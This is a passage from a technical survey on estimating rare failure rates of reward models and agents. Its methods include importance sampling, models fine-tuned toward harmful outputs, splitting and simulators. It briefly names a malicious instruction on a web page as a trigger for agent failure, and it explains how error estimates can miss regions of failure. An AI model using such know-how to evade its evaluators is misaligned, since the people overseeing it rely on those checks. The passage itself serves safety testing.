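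slope = average of d/dα log p_α(y), over failing responses y drawn at α

The token probabilities give this derivative for every response, so one labeled batch supplies both the rate and the slope. If the batch comes from α*, the estimate for another point β on the path is:

P(β) = P(α*) × exp((β − α*) × slope)

To choose α*, they measure how far each altered model has moved from the original, which requires only token probabilities and no labels. They pick a point where failures are common but the estimated log failure rate is still rising at a steady pace.

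In the main example, the model had to compare two secret codes without revealing anything through how long the comparison took. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses were failures, or 12%. If the slope were 1.6, the estimate for the fine-tuned model, at α = −1, would be 12% × exp(−5.5 × 1.6), or about 18 per million. A slope 10% higher would make the estimate 2.4 times smaller, so a long extrapolation needs an accurate slope as well as a straight path.

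For 37 of 41 failure rates, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. The table compares extrapolation with reweighting the same batch and with reweighting a batch from a point chosen by the cross-entropy method. An error of 1 would be perfect, and the spread is the factor by which the estimates vary.

| Method | Median error, short expressions | Median error, whole functions | Spread, whole functions | Labels used |
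|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.4 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting the same batch | 1.35 | 1.30 | 6.3 | 21,500 |
| Reweighting at a point chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.42 | 4.1 | 76,800 |

Reweighting gave about 1% of the true rate for the insecure programs that the altered model never wrote, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. When the altered model did produce nearly all the relevant failures, reweighting was usually closer, and one extrapolated estimate was five times too high. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, since both were far too low for one target.

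### Applying the methods to a reward model

Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring a reward model's errors, because their event is a score above a threshold and they note that a reward model could supply the score. For a reward model that is supposed to reward good behavior, though, most responses above the threshold are harmless. A scoring error also requires a reference judge to find the response harmful:

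joint error rate = Σ P(x) Σ p(y | x) × [D(x, y) = 1 and R(x, y) ≥ c]

The square brackets equal 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An altered model offers the most direct way to estimate this:

1. Draw prompts from the base distribution.
2. For each prompt, sample responses from an altered model and record their probabilities under both models.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
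4. Send only the accepted responses to the harm judge.
5. Average the importance weights of the accepted, harmful responses, counting all others as zero.

Step 4 saves labels when the tester wants only the joint error rate. Estimating the conditional miss rate takes labels for rejected responses too.

A model altered to be harmful may be a poor choice to sample from if its harmful responses are too obvious. Suppose that one ordinary response in 10,000 is harmful and the reward model accepts 10% of those, so that 10 responses per million are scoring errors. Estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% would take about 10 million samples with random sampling. It would take only about 100 from an altered model that made scoring errors half the time, if the different kinds of error occurred in the same proportions as in ordinary responses. But if half of the altered model's responses were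 harmful and the reward model accepted only 2% of those because they were so obvious, only 1% of its responses would be scoring errors. The estimate would then take about 9,900 samples, even with the errors in their ordinary proportions.

The tester should therefore tune the altered model on harmful responses that the reward model accepts. In the cross-entropy criterion, only the event being counted has to change. For retraining, the surrogate could combine an estimate of harm with the reward model's score, though no study has tested this.

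The methods differ in how much they ask of the harm judge:

| Method | Needs a graded score? | What the harm judge must label |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted activations | No | Responses used to choose the settings, and the final sample |
| Iterative unalignment | No, but it needs a smooth surrogate | Responses in every training round, and the final sample |
| Reversed fine-tuning | No | One batch |
| Multilevel splitting | Yes | Every candidate at every level |
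| Tilted sampling with new endings | Yes, though a cheaper related score can guide it | Every response used in the estimate |
| Weighted ensembles | No, if activations define the bins | Finished responses, plus partial ones if harm scores define the bins |
| Activation extrapolation | No, but the event must follow from activations | None |

People could label the single batch of about 1,000 responses for reversed fine-tuning. Iterative unalignment used 38,400 training responses for each single-token event, too many for people to label realistically, so it needs an automatic judge. Multilevel splitting also needs an automatic judge, and that judge must return a degree of harm. The score min(d, R − c) from the cross-entropy section would then cover both conditions.

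Weighted ensembles suit a developer who expects to retrain the reward model because, if activations define the bins, the sampled text and its weights don't depend on that model. However, the gains measured so far are small.

Activation extrapolation is the hardest method to apply, because an outside judge, not the reward model's activations, determines whether a response is harmful. If the judge is also a neural network, a tester could try to extrapolate from both networks' scores, but treating the scores as independent would be a mistake. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the reward model accepts 90% of all responses, assuming independence gives a rate of 90 per million for responses that are both harmful and accepted. The true rate in the example above is 10 per million, because the reward model rejects most harmful responses.

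### Agents that use tools

An agent sends commands to other software and reads the results before it continues, so its trajectory is no longer just text from the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* outlines an extension to conversations, in which a second model plays the user. The importance weight is then a product over the tested model's own turns:

w = Π p(yₜ | everything before turn t) / q(yₜ | everything before turn t)

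As with the state-dependent proposals for simulators, the probabilities of the user's replies and of the results of an agent's commands cancel in the weight. The tester still needs a simulated environment to produce those results, as with cars and aircraft, because running dangerous commands on real files or accounts could do damage. The study did not test this extension, and it left out models that reason at length before they answer. For those models, the weight has to include the probability of both the reasoning and the answer.

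Copying an unfinished run is also harder than copying unfinished text. Splitting and weighted ensembles continue several copies from the same point, so the tester must save the state of the files, programs and accounts and restore it for each copy. A tester who cannot do this could replay the earlier commands, as adaptive stress testing does with random seeds, but only if the environment responds the same way each time.

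Altering the model makes only the agent's own unusual choices more common. If a failure begins when a web page contains a malicious instruction or a backup is missing, the tester also has to make those conditions more common in the simulated environment. Correcting the estimate for this change requires knowing how often the conditions occur in real use, which can't be determined from the model's token probabilities.

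## Why estimates have high variance or miss failures

When a few samples with very large weights make up most of an importance sampling estimate, the reported standard error is also large, so the tester knows to collect more samples. A failure is harder to notice when the proposal almost never produces some kinds of scoring error, because the estimate is then too low but its standard error can still be small.

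### An error region that the proposal misses

Suppose the reward model in the braking example has a second weakness. When the car ahead accelerates extremely hard, at x = −4.7 or less, the automated car speeds up after it and gets into danger, and the reward model accepts this too. Such values have a probability of 1.30 × 10⁻⁶, so the joint error rate rises from 3.40 to 4.70 per million.

The normal proposal centered at 4.5 can produce these values, so the support condition holds and the estimate is unbiased. But it produces one only about once in 5.6 × 10¹⁹ draws, and that draw would have a weight of at least 38 trillion. The estimate is correct on average only because of these weights, which no real test will ever contain. In practice the estimate settles near 3.40 per million, 28% too low. Its reported relative error is about 10% with 510 samples and 1% with 51,000, so a larger sample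 makes the wrong answer look more certain. A true relative error of 10% would take about 10²¹ samples with this proposal, compared with 21 million with plain random sampling.

This is a failure of coverage, meaning that the proposal does not give adequate probability to every region where the rare event occurs. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens in a class of similar problems. In these problems, the event occurs above γ or below −kγ, and the tester centers the proposal at γ. If k is less than 3, the true relative error grows exponentially with γ, but a sample of realistic size gives an estimate close to the probability of the upper region alone. A second region more than three times as far out as the first would be too improbable to matter. In the braking example, γ is 4.5 and k is about 1.04. According to *Certifiable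 Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), this effect makes the set of failures look smaller than it is.

Repeating the test may not reveal that it misses failures. In the pendulum experiments of *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, the single proposal that missed one direction of fall gave estimates about half the true rate, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points over ten repetitions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) reports a similar result for a two-variable problem with three failure regions. At the rarest setting, estimates from 50 runs of an established cross-entropy method varied by about 7%, but their average was 24% off because the samples rarely reached the third region.

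*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* gives an extreme case, using a simulated car that has to brake when the car in front stops. A crash requires the obstacle detector to miss the car ahead many times in a row. One proposal made the detector miss half the time at every step. It caused crashes in 77 of 100 runs and gave a crash probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error of 18%. A learned proposal, which lowered the detection rate only when the cars were close, gave about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly 10³³ times as high.

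The first proposal produced many crashes, but they included many misses that weren't needed to cause a crash, which made them extremely improbable under the base distribution. Increasing its runs from 100 to 1,000 raised the estimate 18,000-fold. When an estimate keeps rising as the sample grows, it may be unreliable in a way the standard error doesn't show.

Altered language models can fail in the same way. For example, the altered model that Reichherzer and colleagues used wrote none of the insecure programs that direct sampling had found.

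### Why long episodes need more samples

Even a proposal that covers every error region can have very high variance if it also changes variables unrelated to the errors. Suppose each braking event has 40 other variables, such as the weather and the positions of distant cars. Each has a standard normal distribution and no effect on danger or on the reward model's score. A proposal fitted to a small sample might still shift each of them by 0.5 because of chance patterns in that sample.

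Shifting one standard normal variable by δ multiplies the second moment M by exp(δ²). For 40 variables shifted by 0.5 each, the factor is:

exp(40 × 0.5²) = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

In the original braking example, with one error region, reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 13 million samples instead of 510. Random sampling needs 29 million, so most of the benefit is gone.

The same thing happens over the steps of a long episode. If each token of a response independently raises the second moment by 2%, a 500-token response raises it about 20,000-fold. This growth is one reason to switch from an altered language model back to the original partway through a response.

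This kind of high variance can also go unnoticed. The 40 extra variables multiply each weight by a factor with a mean of 1 but a median of 0.007. Half of the estimate's average value comes from factors above 148, which occur about once in 1,300 draws. A test with 510 samples contains about 255 scoring errors, and in 82% of such tests, none of those errors has a factor above 148. In those tests, the estimate averages about half the true rate.

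Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derive a different rule for the sample size. An estimate for a rare event becomes reliable at roughly exp(L) samples, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the natural distribution of errors from the proposal. The 40 shifted variables add 5 to L, which multiplies the required sample size by about 150 instead of 22,000.

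The variance formula gives a sample size that guarantees a chosen relative error, but very rare, very large weights can make that size far larger than a typical test needs. The exp(L) rule gives the approximate sample size below which a test usually fails, and with weights this uneven, a dependable estimate can take many times more samples. Both sample sizes grow exponentially with the number of shifted variables. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) finds a similar threshold based on the average squared weight. As the number of dimensions grows, the method works if the sample size grows faster than that average and fails if it grows more slowly.

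### Checking the weights

Testers often summarize the weights as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) points out that the proper definition of effective sample size compares the variances of two estimators and therefore depends on the quantity being estimated. The formula above uses only the weights, so it gives the same value whatever the tester wants to measure.

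The effective sample size over all the weights can be misleadingly low or high. In the original braking example, it is typically about 3 for 510 weights, because the largest weights belong to the few ordinary trajectories far below 4.5. Those trajectories count as zero in the estimate, so their weights don't affect it. Using only the scoring errors gives an effective sample size of about 84, which agrees with the 10% relative error. Under plain random sampling, all 510 weights are 1 and the effective sample size is 510, but the sample almost certainly contains no scoring errors.

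Restricting the formula to scoring errors fixes this problem, but the restricted formula cannot detect an error region that the sample missed. If the second error region were added, the sample would look the same and the effective sample size would still be 84.

The reported standard error has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, however hard the problem is. That sample size can be as large as about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result matters mainly in principle. They also give a practical example with 100 coin flips, where the correct answer is 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million, but comparing it with the actual error showed that it was misleading.

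They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only if this average is small, such as 1%. The check worked well in their coin example, but they also describe a case where it fails, in which one outcome has about half the probability and the proposal almost never picks it. The braking example with two regions is similar. If the tester applies the check to the scoring errors, the largest share is about 0.2% with 5,100 samples, even though the sample contains nothing from the second region.

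### When one wrong label dominates the estimate

A single mistake by the reference judge can also ruin an estimate. Suppose that the 510 samples include an ordinary, safe trajectory at x = 2, which the reward model rightly accepts but the judge wrongly labels dangerous. It then counts as a scoring error with this weight:

w(2) = exp(10.125 − 4.5 × 2) = 3.08

After dividing by 510, a single sample at 2 adds about 0.006 to an estimate that should be 0.0000034, making it about 1,800 times too high. Samples this low are not unusual, since about three of the 510 lie at 2 or below.

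Suppose the judge wrongly flags one safe trajectory in 10,000, as in the earlier example. The average estimate over many tests is then 103 per million, the same as with random sampling. But about 98% of tests with 510 samples contain no false alarm and give an estimate near 3.4 per million. Estimates from the remaining tests vary widely, depending on where the false alarm falls. A tester who runs the test once will therefore probably get a good estimate, but cannot rely on it.

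If people reviewed the most influential items, as at Pinterest, they would have to check only one trajectory here to remove almost all of the error. The tester should not discard such a trajectory just because its weight looks implausible, because a real scoring error from a region that the proposal rarely samples would also appear as a single huge weight. It might be the only sign that the region exists.

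### Mixing in the base distribution

A common remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws some of the samples from the base distribution and the rest from the proposal. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this puts an upper limit on the weights. If a tenth of the samples come from the base distribution, the weight is:

w(τ) = b(τ) / (0.1 b(τ) + 0.9 q(τ))

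This can never exceed 10, as long as the tester chooses the distribution once per episode and not at every step.

When the proposal is good, the mixture needs only slightly more samples, about 580 instead of 510 in the original braking example. When there is a second region, the mixture rules out weights in the trillions but hardly helps to find that region. Only one sample in 7.7 million would fall at −4.7 or below, and a relative error of 10% would take about 59 million samples. That is far fewer than 10²¹ but almost three times as many as random sampling needs.

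A limit of 10 is also very high for an estimate this small, because one scoring error with a weight of 10 would add 0.02 to the result of a 510-sample test.

In the pendulum experiments, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* compared 12 setups with and without a defensive mixture. With the mixture, the average error rose in seven setups, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The paper's explanation is that the base distribution never produced a failure, so the samples drawn from it added nothing. A defensive mixture helps guard against extreme weights, but the tester still has to look for missing regions another way.

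### Using several proposals

If the tester knows about both error regions, they can give each its own proposal. Drawing half the samples from a normal distribution centered at 4.5 and half from one centered at −4.7 gives the correct rate of 4.70 per million, and about 630 samples are enough for a relative error of 10%.

A single normal distribution cannot do this, even if the tester fits it to errors from both regions. The cross-entropy method would set its mean to the weighted average of all the errors, about 2.05, which lies between the two regions and far from both. Reaching a relative error of 10% would then take more than a trillion samples.

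With several proposals, the tester should divide a trajectory's base probability by its average probability under all of them, not just its probability under the proposal that produced it. This prevents a very large weight when one proposal produces a trajectory that is typical of another. In the pendulum experiments with pushes of any size, the average error was 10% with two directly learned proposals and 14% with four, so adding more did not help. The algorithm that first learned the probability of failure from each state gained less from a second proposal, because both of its proposals were fitted to cover both directions instead of each specializing in one.

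Adding proposal components helps only if the search finds the failure regions. In Gao and Karniadakis's three-region problem, going from three components to six raised the error at the rarest setting from 24% to 31%. Their own method begins by drawing every sample from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. It then gradually shifts to a narrower proposal and removes unneeded components. This reduced the error to 8%, although individual runs varied more, by about 15%.

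Adaptive stress testing can find several kinds of reward model scoring errors to build proposal distributions around, but no such search can prove that it has found them all.

### Limiting or smoothing the weights

Another approach changes the largest weights directly. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a rule by Ionides that caps each weight at √N times the average weight. The estimate then has finite variance whenever the average weight is finite, even if the average squared weight is not. Pareto smoothing is a gentler method. It fits a standard curve for extreme values to the largest weights and replaces them with values from the curve. Both methods introduce bias. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that capping biases the largest weights downward.

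The case with 40 irrelevant variables shows how large this bias can be. With 510 samples, the uncapped estimate has a standard error of about 16 times the true rate. Capping each weighted error at about 23 (√510) times the true average reduces the standard error to less than a tenth of the true rate, but the estimate is then about 75% below the true rate on average. In a safety test, this estimate would look precise while making the reward model seem safer than it is.

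Capping doesn't solve the label problem either. In the test with the mislabeled trajectory at x = 2, applying Ionides's rule to the scoring errors would lower that trajectory's weight from 3.08 to 0.14, but the estimate would still be about 80 times too high.

Smoothing the weights is safer when it is done only while fitting the proposal. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* does this by raising each weight to the power 0.1, so a trajectory with 10 billion times the weight of another counts only 10 times as much. Without this step, a few trajectories could dominate the fit and stall the search before it reached the crashes. The final estimate uses fresh samples and their full weights, so the smoothing adds no bias.

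The fitted proposal can still be poor, because nearly equal weights favor extreme trajectories over likely ones. It worked fairly well in this test. About half of the final runs crashed, and three different graded scores gave estimates between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary sampling could not check these estimates, because 10,000 runs produced no crash.

### Deep-PrAE and a guaranteed upper bound

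Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation) to avoid undetected underestimates. The method estimates the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain every failure, rather than the failure probability itself.

That certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, that making any variable more extreme never turns a failure into a safe outcome. In the original braking example, suppose testing finds no scoring error at x = 4.4 but finds one at 4.6. Under the assumption, there are no errors below 4.4, and everything above 4.6 is an error. The error rate must then lie between P(x ≥ 4.6), or 2.1 per million, and P(x ≥ 4.4), or 5.4 per million. With more variables, each safe result rules out failures at every point where no variable is more extreme.

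The method has four steps:

1. Collect a first set of labeled samples with any rare-event method, such as cross-entropy.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe outcomes. Adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes that the safe samples rule out.
3. Find the most likely point in the region that the network classifies as failures. Set aside the part of the region that lies beyond this point, find the most likely point in the rest, and repeat until nothing is left.
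4. Center a normal proposal on each of these points, sample from all of them, and estimate the probability of the whole region.

The boxes alone would give a valid bound, but their jagged edges create a very large number of points in step 3, far more than the network's smoother boundary creates.

The first test of Deep-PrAE used a two-variable problem with two separate most likely failure points and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. A cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though its first samples came from the same single-normal method that had failed. A cross-entropy method with two normal components also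 did well, but a tester would have to know that two were enough.

In the second test, one car followed another for 60 seconds while the leading car changed its acceleration 15 times at random. Deep-PrAE needed 42 proposals, compared with 5,644 when the researchers used the boxes alone. Its bounds were consistent with each other, but nobody knew the true crash rate, and random sampling produced no crashes.

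The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption. For the driving test, the researchers supported this assumption by plotting pairs of variables drawn from five of the 15, with the others held fixed. These plots are some evidence, but far from a proof. The method also assumes normally distributed inputs, although the researchers expect it to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and other light-tailed distributions. The bound is itself an estimate with some sampling error, and it is valid only if the base distribution is right.

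Scoring errors may violate the assumption even when danger satisfies it. A reward model could accept a moderately hard collision but reject a severe one because it is obvious, so making the collision worse would remove the scoring error. The second braking region also violates the assumption, because errors occur at both ends of the scale with safe values between them. A tester would have to bound each side separately and add the results.

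The tester can avoid the first problem by applying the method to danger alone. The joint error rate counts only errors on dangerous behavior, so an upper bound on the probability of danger is also an upper bound on the joint error rate. In the original braking example, this bound would be at least 32 per million, about nine times the true joint rate. That may be enough if the tester only needs to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Neither version suits text very well, because there is no obvious way to define one sentence as a more extreme version of another.

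### What to report with an estimate

A reader can judge an estimated error rate only if the tester also reports how the search went. The tester should count every simulation and label used to fit the proposal, as well as those in the final sample. The tester should also describe every proposal tried, including any that were dropped, because choosing the one with the smallest standard error can favor a proposal that misses an error region. In the braking example with two error regions, the one-sided proposal reaches a reported relative error of 10% after 510 samples, while the correct two-sided one needs 630.

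The report should also give the number of scoring errors in the final sample, their effective sample size and the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight. It should state whether a person confirmed the labels of the most heavily weighted errors.

Repeated runs are more informative if each one restarts the search from a different point, because repeating only the final sampling step reuses the same proposal, including any gaps in it. The tester should compare both the estimated rates and the kinds of error found in each run. A kind that appears in only one of five runs suggests that others may still be missing.

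Finally, the tester can check the method on a less rare event that random sampling can measure. In the braking example with two regions, suppose the tester counts every trajectory within 1.5 of an error, meaning x of 3 or more or −3.2 or less. The 510 samples from the one-sided proposal would give a rate of about 1.35 per thousand. A separate random sample of 50,000 would contain about 102 such events, or 2.04 per thousand. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to justify examining the events in the random sample. About a third of them would come from the side that the proposal missed.

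This check works only if the less rare event includes near misses from every error region, and passing it doesn't guarantee accuracy at the rarer threshold. In Gao and Karniadakis's three-region problem, the established method with six components was off by 6% on average at the least rare setting but by 31% at the rarest. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) found that the bias of two other methods also generally grew as failures became rarer. Testers should therefore run the check at several thresholds and report whether the gap widens as the event becomes rarer.

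## Errors in the simulator

Restarting a search or comparing its result with random sampling can expose a poor proposal. Neither check can expose a wrong simulator, because both sides of the comparison come from the same one. Let p_sim be the joint error rate in the simulator and p_real the rate in actual use. The error of an estimate then has two parts:

estimate − p_real = (estimate − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real)

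Running more simulations shrinks the first bracket, the sampling error, but does not change the second, the simulator error.

In the braking example, the simulator draws x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation on real roads is 1.1, the true joint error rate is 21.5 per million, over six times the simulated rate of 3.40 per million. The estimate has a standard error of 0.34 per million with 510 importance samples and 0.034 per million with 51,000. In both cases it is about 18 per million too low, and this error can't be detected from the sample.

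When an event is rare, a small error in the simulator can cause a large error in the estimated rate. If the real standard deviation were only 1% higher than the simulated one, the true error rate would be 23% higher. A tester would need to measure about 22,000 real braking events to keep this source of error near 10%. That is far fewer than 29 million, but on average fewer than one of those measurements would be above 4, so the tester would still be assuming that the normal curve holds in the range where the scoring errors occur.

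With a standard deviation of 1.1, dangerous outcomes become 4.4 times as common, but the conditional miss rate, the share of those outcomes that the reward model accepts, rises only from 10.7% to 15.5%. A simulator that gets frequencies wrong may therefore still be useful for comparing two reward models.

### Four kinds of simulator error

The table changes one thing at a time in the braking example. The simulator gives 3.4 scoring errors per million in every row.

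| Simulator error | What happens in reality | True rate per million | Bias in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frequencies | The standard deviation of x is 1.1 | 21.5 | Too low if dangerous conditions are more common in reality, too high if they are rarer |
| Wrong dynamics | Brakes are weaker, so an outcome at x is as severe as a simulated one at x + 0.2 | 8.5 | Too low if the simulator makes accepted dangerous outcomes too rare, too high if it makes them too common |
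| Unrealistic sensor input | Camera images are less clear, and the reward model accepts everything from 4.2 upward | 13.3 | Either way |
| Missing events | Cars ahead sometimes accelerate extremely hard, which the simulator leaves out | 4.7 | Too low |

Wrong frequencies are the easiest simulator errors to correct. For example, O'Kelly and colleagues' traffic model could assign the wrong probabilities to drivers' rare maneuvers. If the tester gets better data, they can keep the old simulations and recalculate only the importance weights, because the numerator of each weight is the base probability. Reweighting the original 510 samples for a standard deviation of 1.1 gives 21.5 per million, with a relative error of about 9%.

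New weights cannot correct wrong dynamics, because the simulator computed the wrong outcome for each disturbance. The tester has to fix the simulator and run it again. Learned simulators such as ReQueST's trajectory model can make this error wherever they had little training data.

Unrealistic sensor input is a particular problem for a reward model that scores video. A collision test reads the cars' positions from the simulator, so poor graphics don't affect its result. But the reward model may fail to recognize a rendered pedestrian and accept a collision that it would reject in real footage, which makes the estimate too high. Conversely, real headlight glare might hide a pedestrian whom the reward model detects easily in a simulator without glare, which makes the estimate too low. If the two effects canceled, the estimated rate would be right, but the sample would still contain the wrong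 errors for retraining.

If the simulator cannot produce an event, the estimated joint error rate leaves out any scoring errors that event would have caused, and is too low by their total probability. Changing the proposal distribution cannot recover these errors, because it only changes how often the simulator produces events it can already produce. The estimated conditional miss rate may be too high or too low, depending on whether the reward model handles the missing dangers better or worse than the others.

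A language model that answers a single prompt needs no simulator, so the main risk is a wrong distribution of prompts. Agents that use tools have all four problems, because someone has to build the files, websites and simulated users they interact with.

### Why a search finds the simulator's flaws

A search tries many trajectories and keeps those with the most extreme predicted results. These can include trajectories that only look dangerous because of simulator errors, along with those that really are dangerous.

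Suppose a bug in the braking simulator turns every event above x = 6 into a violent crash. These events have a probability of about one in a billion, so the bug can account for at most 0.03% of the simulated joint error rate. A search for the most violent crash would still return one of them. The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing helps the search avoid these events, but it doesn't help with a bug that occurs in ordinary conditions. Such a bug would also raise the estimated rate.

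*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how this selection develops during a search with latent world models, which are learned simulators that predict the future as a compressed description of an image. A cross-entropy planner uses such a model to look for actions that lead to a goal. It runs 30 rounds of 300 action sequences each, looking for the smallest predicted distance from the goal.

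After every round, the researchers also carried out the current plan in the task's own simulator, which stood in for reality. In one task, called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate on 148 problems changed as follows:

| Planning rounds | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.28 |

The predicted cost kept falling while success declined. By round 30, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the previously solved problems. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

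The learned model's predicted cost was about as low for failing plans as for successful ones, and the best measure of how unusual a predicted trajectory looked was only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart. Longer search did harm because it left the planner choosing mostly on the model's errors. At round 10 on Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at round 20 only 44% did.

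Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to faulty training data. The recorded images showed the agent moving twice as far per action as the stored positions did. The model passed its ordinary validation test but underestimated how far an action moves the agent. The failing plans used actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82.

The proposed repair, the round-trip check, needs no corrected data. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and infers the total action that would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match. With this penalty, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success only to 0.52.

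The check is worth using only where the planner has this problem. It brought no significant gain in the combinations with few lost problems, and in one of them success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. It tests only whether a plan agrees with the model's own predictions, so it cannot detect wrong frequencies or missing events.

These planners were looking for ways to reach a goal, not for scoring errors, but the researchers expect the same behavior wherever a planner optimizes against a learned dynamics or reward model, and a search for scoring errors in a learned simulator uses both. A tester with a more trustworthy simulator can rerun each round's best trajectory in it and count how many are still scoring errors. If that number falls as the search continues, the later rounds are finding flaws in the learned simulator.

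### Confirming failures in a more detailed simulator

Detailed simulators are often too slow for a full search. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search a cheap simulator first and then use the detailed one to confirm what they find. Simply replaying the same disturbances might not work, because a small difference between the simulators can turn a crash into a near miss. They therefore use the backward algorithm, which learns from a single example:

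1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Start the detailed simulator from a point near the end of that failure, and train a neural network to choose disturbances that still lead to a failure.
3. When the network succeeds, move the starting point earlier and train again. The network may depart from the original disturbances if others work better.
4. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, reject the candidate as a product of the cheap simulator.

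False candidates usually cost little to reject, because the first runs cover only the last moments of the episode.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four differences between the cheap and detailed simulators.

| The cheap simulator has | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
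| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filter for noisy sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| A much simpler perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The method saves computation only if a step in the simpler simulator takes much less computation than a step in the detailed one. In the third row, 112,000 simpler steps replace 26,200 detailed ones, so a simpler step has to take less than about a quarter of the computation of a detailed step. Industrial simulators can easily be slow enough to meet this condition. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, the 265,450 steps of the preceding search in the simpler simulator would have taken about 27 days.

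Starting with the network already trained in the less detailed simulator further reduced the number of steps needed in the detailed one, to as few as 2,750. In other cases, starting with that network found no failure but training from scratch did, so finding nothing with the pretrained network isn't enough to reject a candidate. Every case study in the table ended in a confirmed failure, so the table doesn't show how reliably the method rejects false candidates.

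For a reward model, the tester would recompute both the reference label and the reward model's score in the detailed simulator. This can remove scoring errors that exist only in the simpler simulator, but it doesn't search for errors that appear only in the detailed one. Koren and colleagues warn that this bias could lead to serious underestimates if a tester used the method to calculate a total failure probability. It is safer to center some proposals on the confirmed errors, add others from a direct search of the detailed simulator, and calculate the rate from new runs of that simulator. The result still depends on how well the detailed simulator matches reality.

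### Correcting an estimate with paired runs

A tester can measure simulator error directly by running the same situation in reality and in the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few such pairs with many extra simulations:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

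If simulated runs succeed 80% of the time, and the real runs in pairs of simulated and real runs succeed 10 percentage points less often than the simulated ones, the corrected estimate is 70%. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, as long as the tester chooses the pairs at random from the situations of interest.

One study tested this on a robot arm that picks up toy food and other objects. For one policy, the study used 60 paired objects and up to 700 extra simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same interval without simulation would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot, by the study's measure of savings. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, simulation saved more than 20% of the real trials.

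Extra simulations soon stopped helping, because the interval cannot become much narrower than the uncertainty in the correction. In another test of the second policy, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation brought no benefit. The method still gave a wide interval that correctly reflected the uncertainty.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a similar correction that gives less influence to a poorly matched simulator. With n pairs, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ, the variance is the following fraction of what the real runs alone would give:

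1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)

One test of the method used real drives that a simulator had reconstructed from sensor recordings. With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulations, the method estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections as precisely as 807 real drives would. The gain was negligible for a four-legged robot whose simulated and real results had a correlation of only 0.07. Training a network to predict the real result raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only 6%, partly because the training used 50 of the 200 pairs.

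*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applied the paired correction to robot manipulation, using a simulator that reconstructs real scenes in 3D. All three studies estimate average performance, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

Estimates for rare events are much harder to correct. If the true rate of scoring errors is 21.5 per million, there is a 98% chance that 1,000 random pairs contain no real error. The simulated runs in those pairs will almost certainly contain none either. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at the simulator's wrong value of 3.4 per million.

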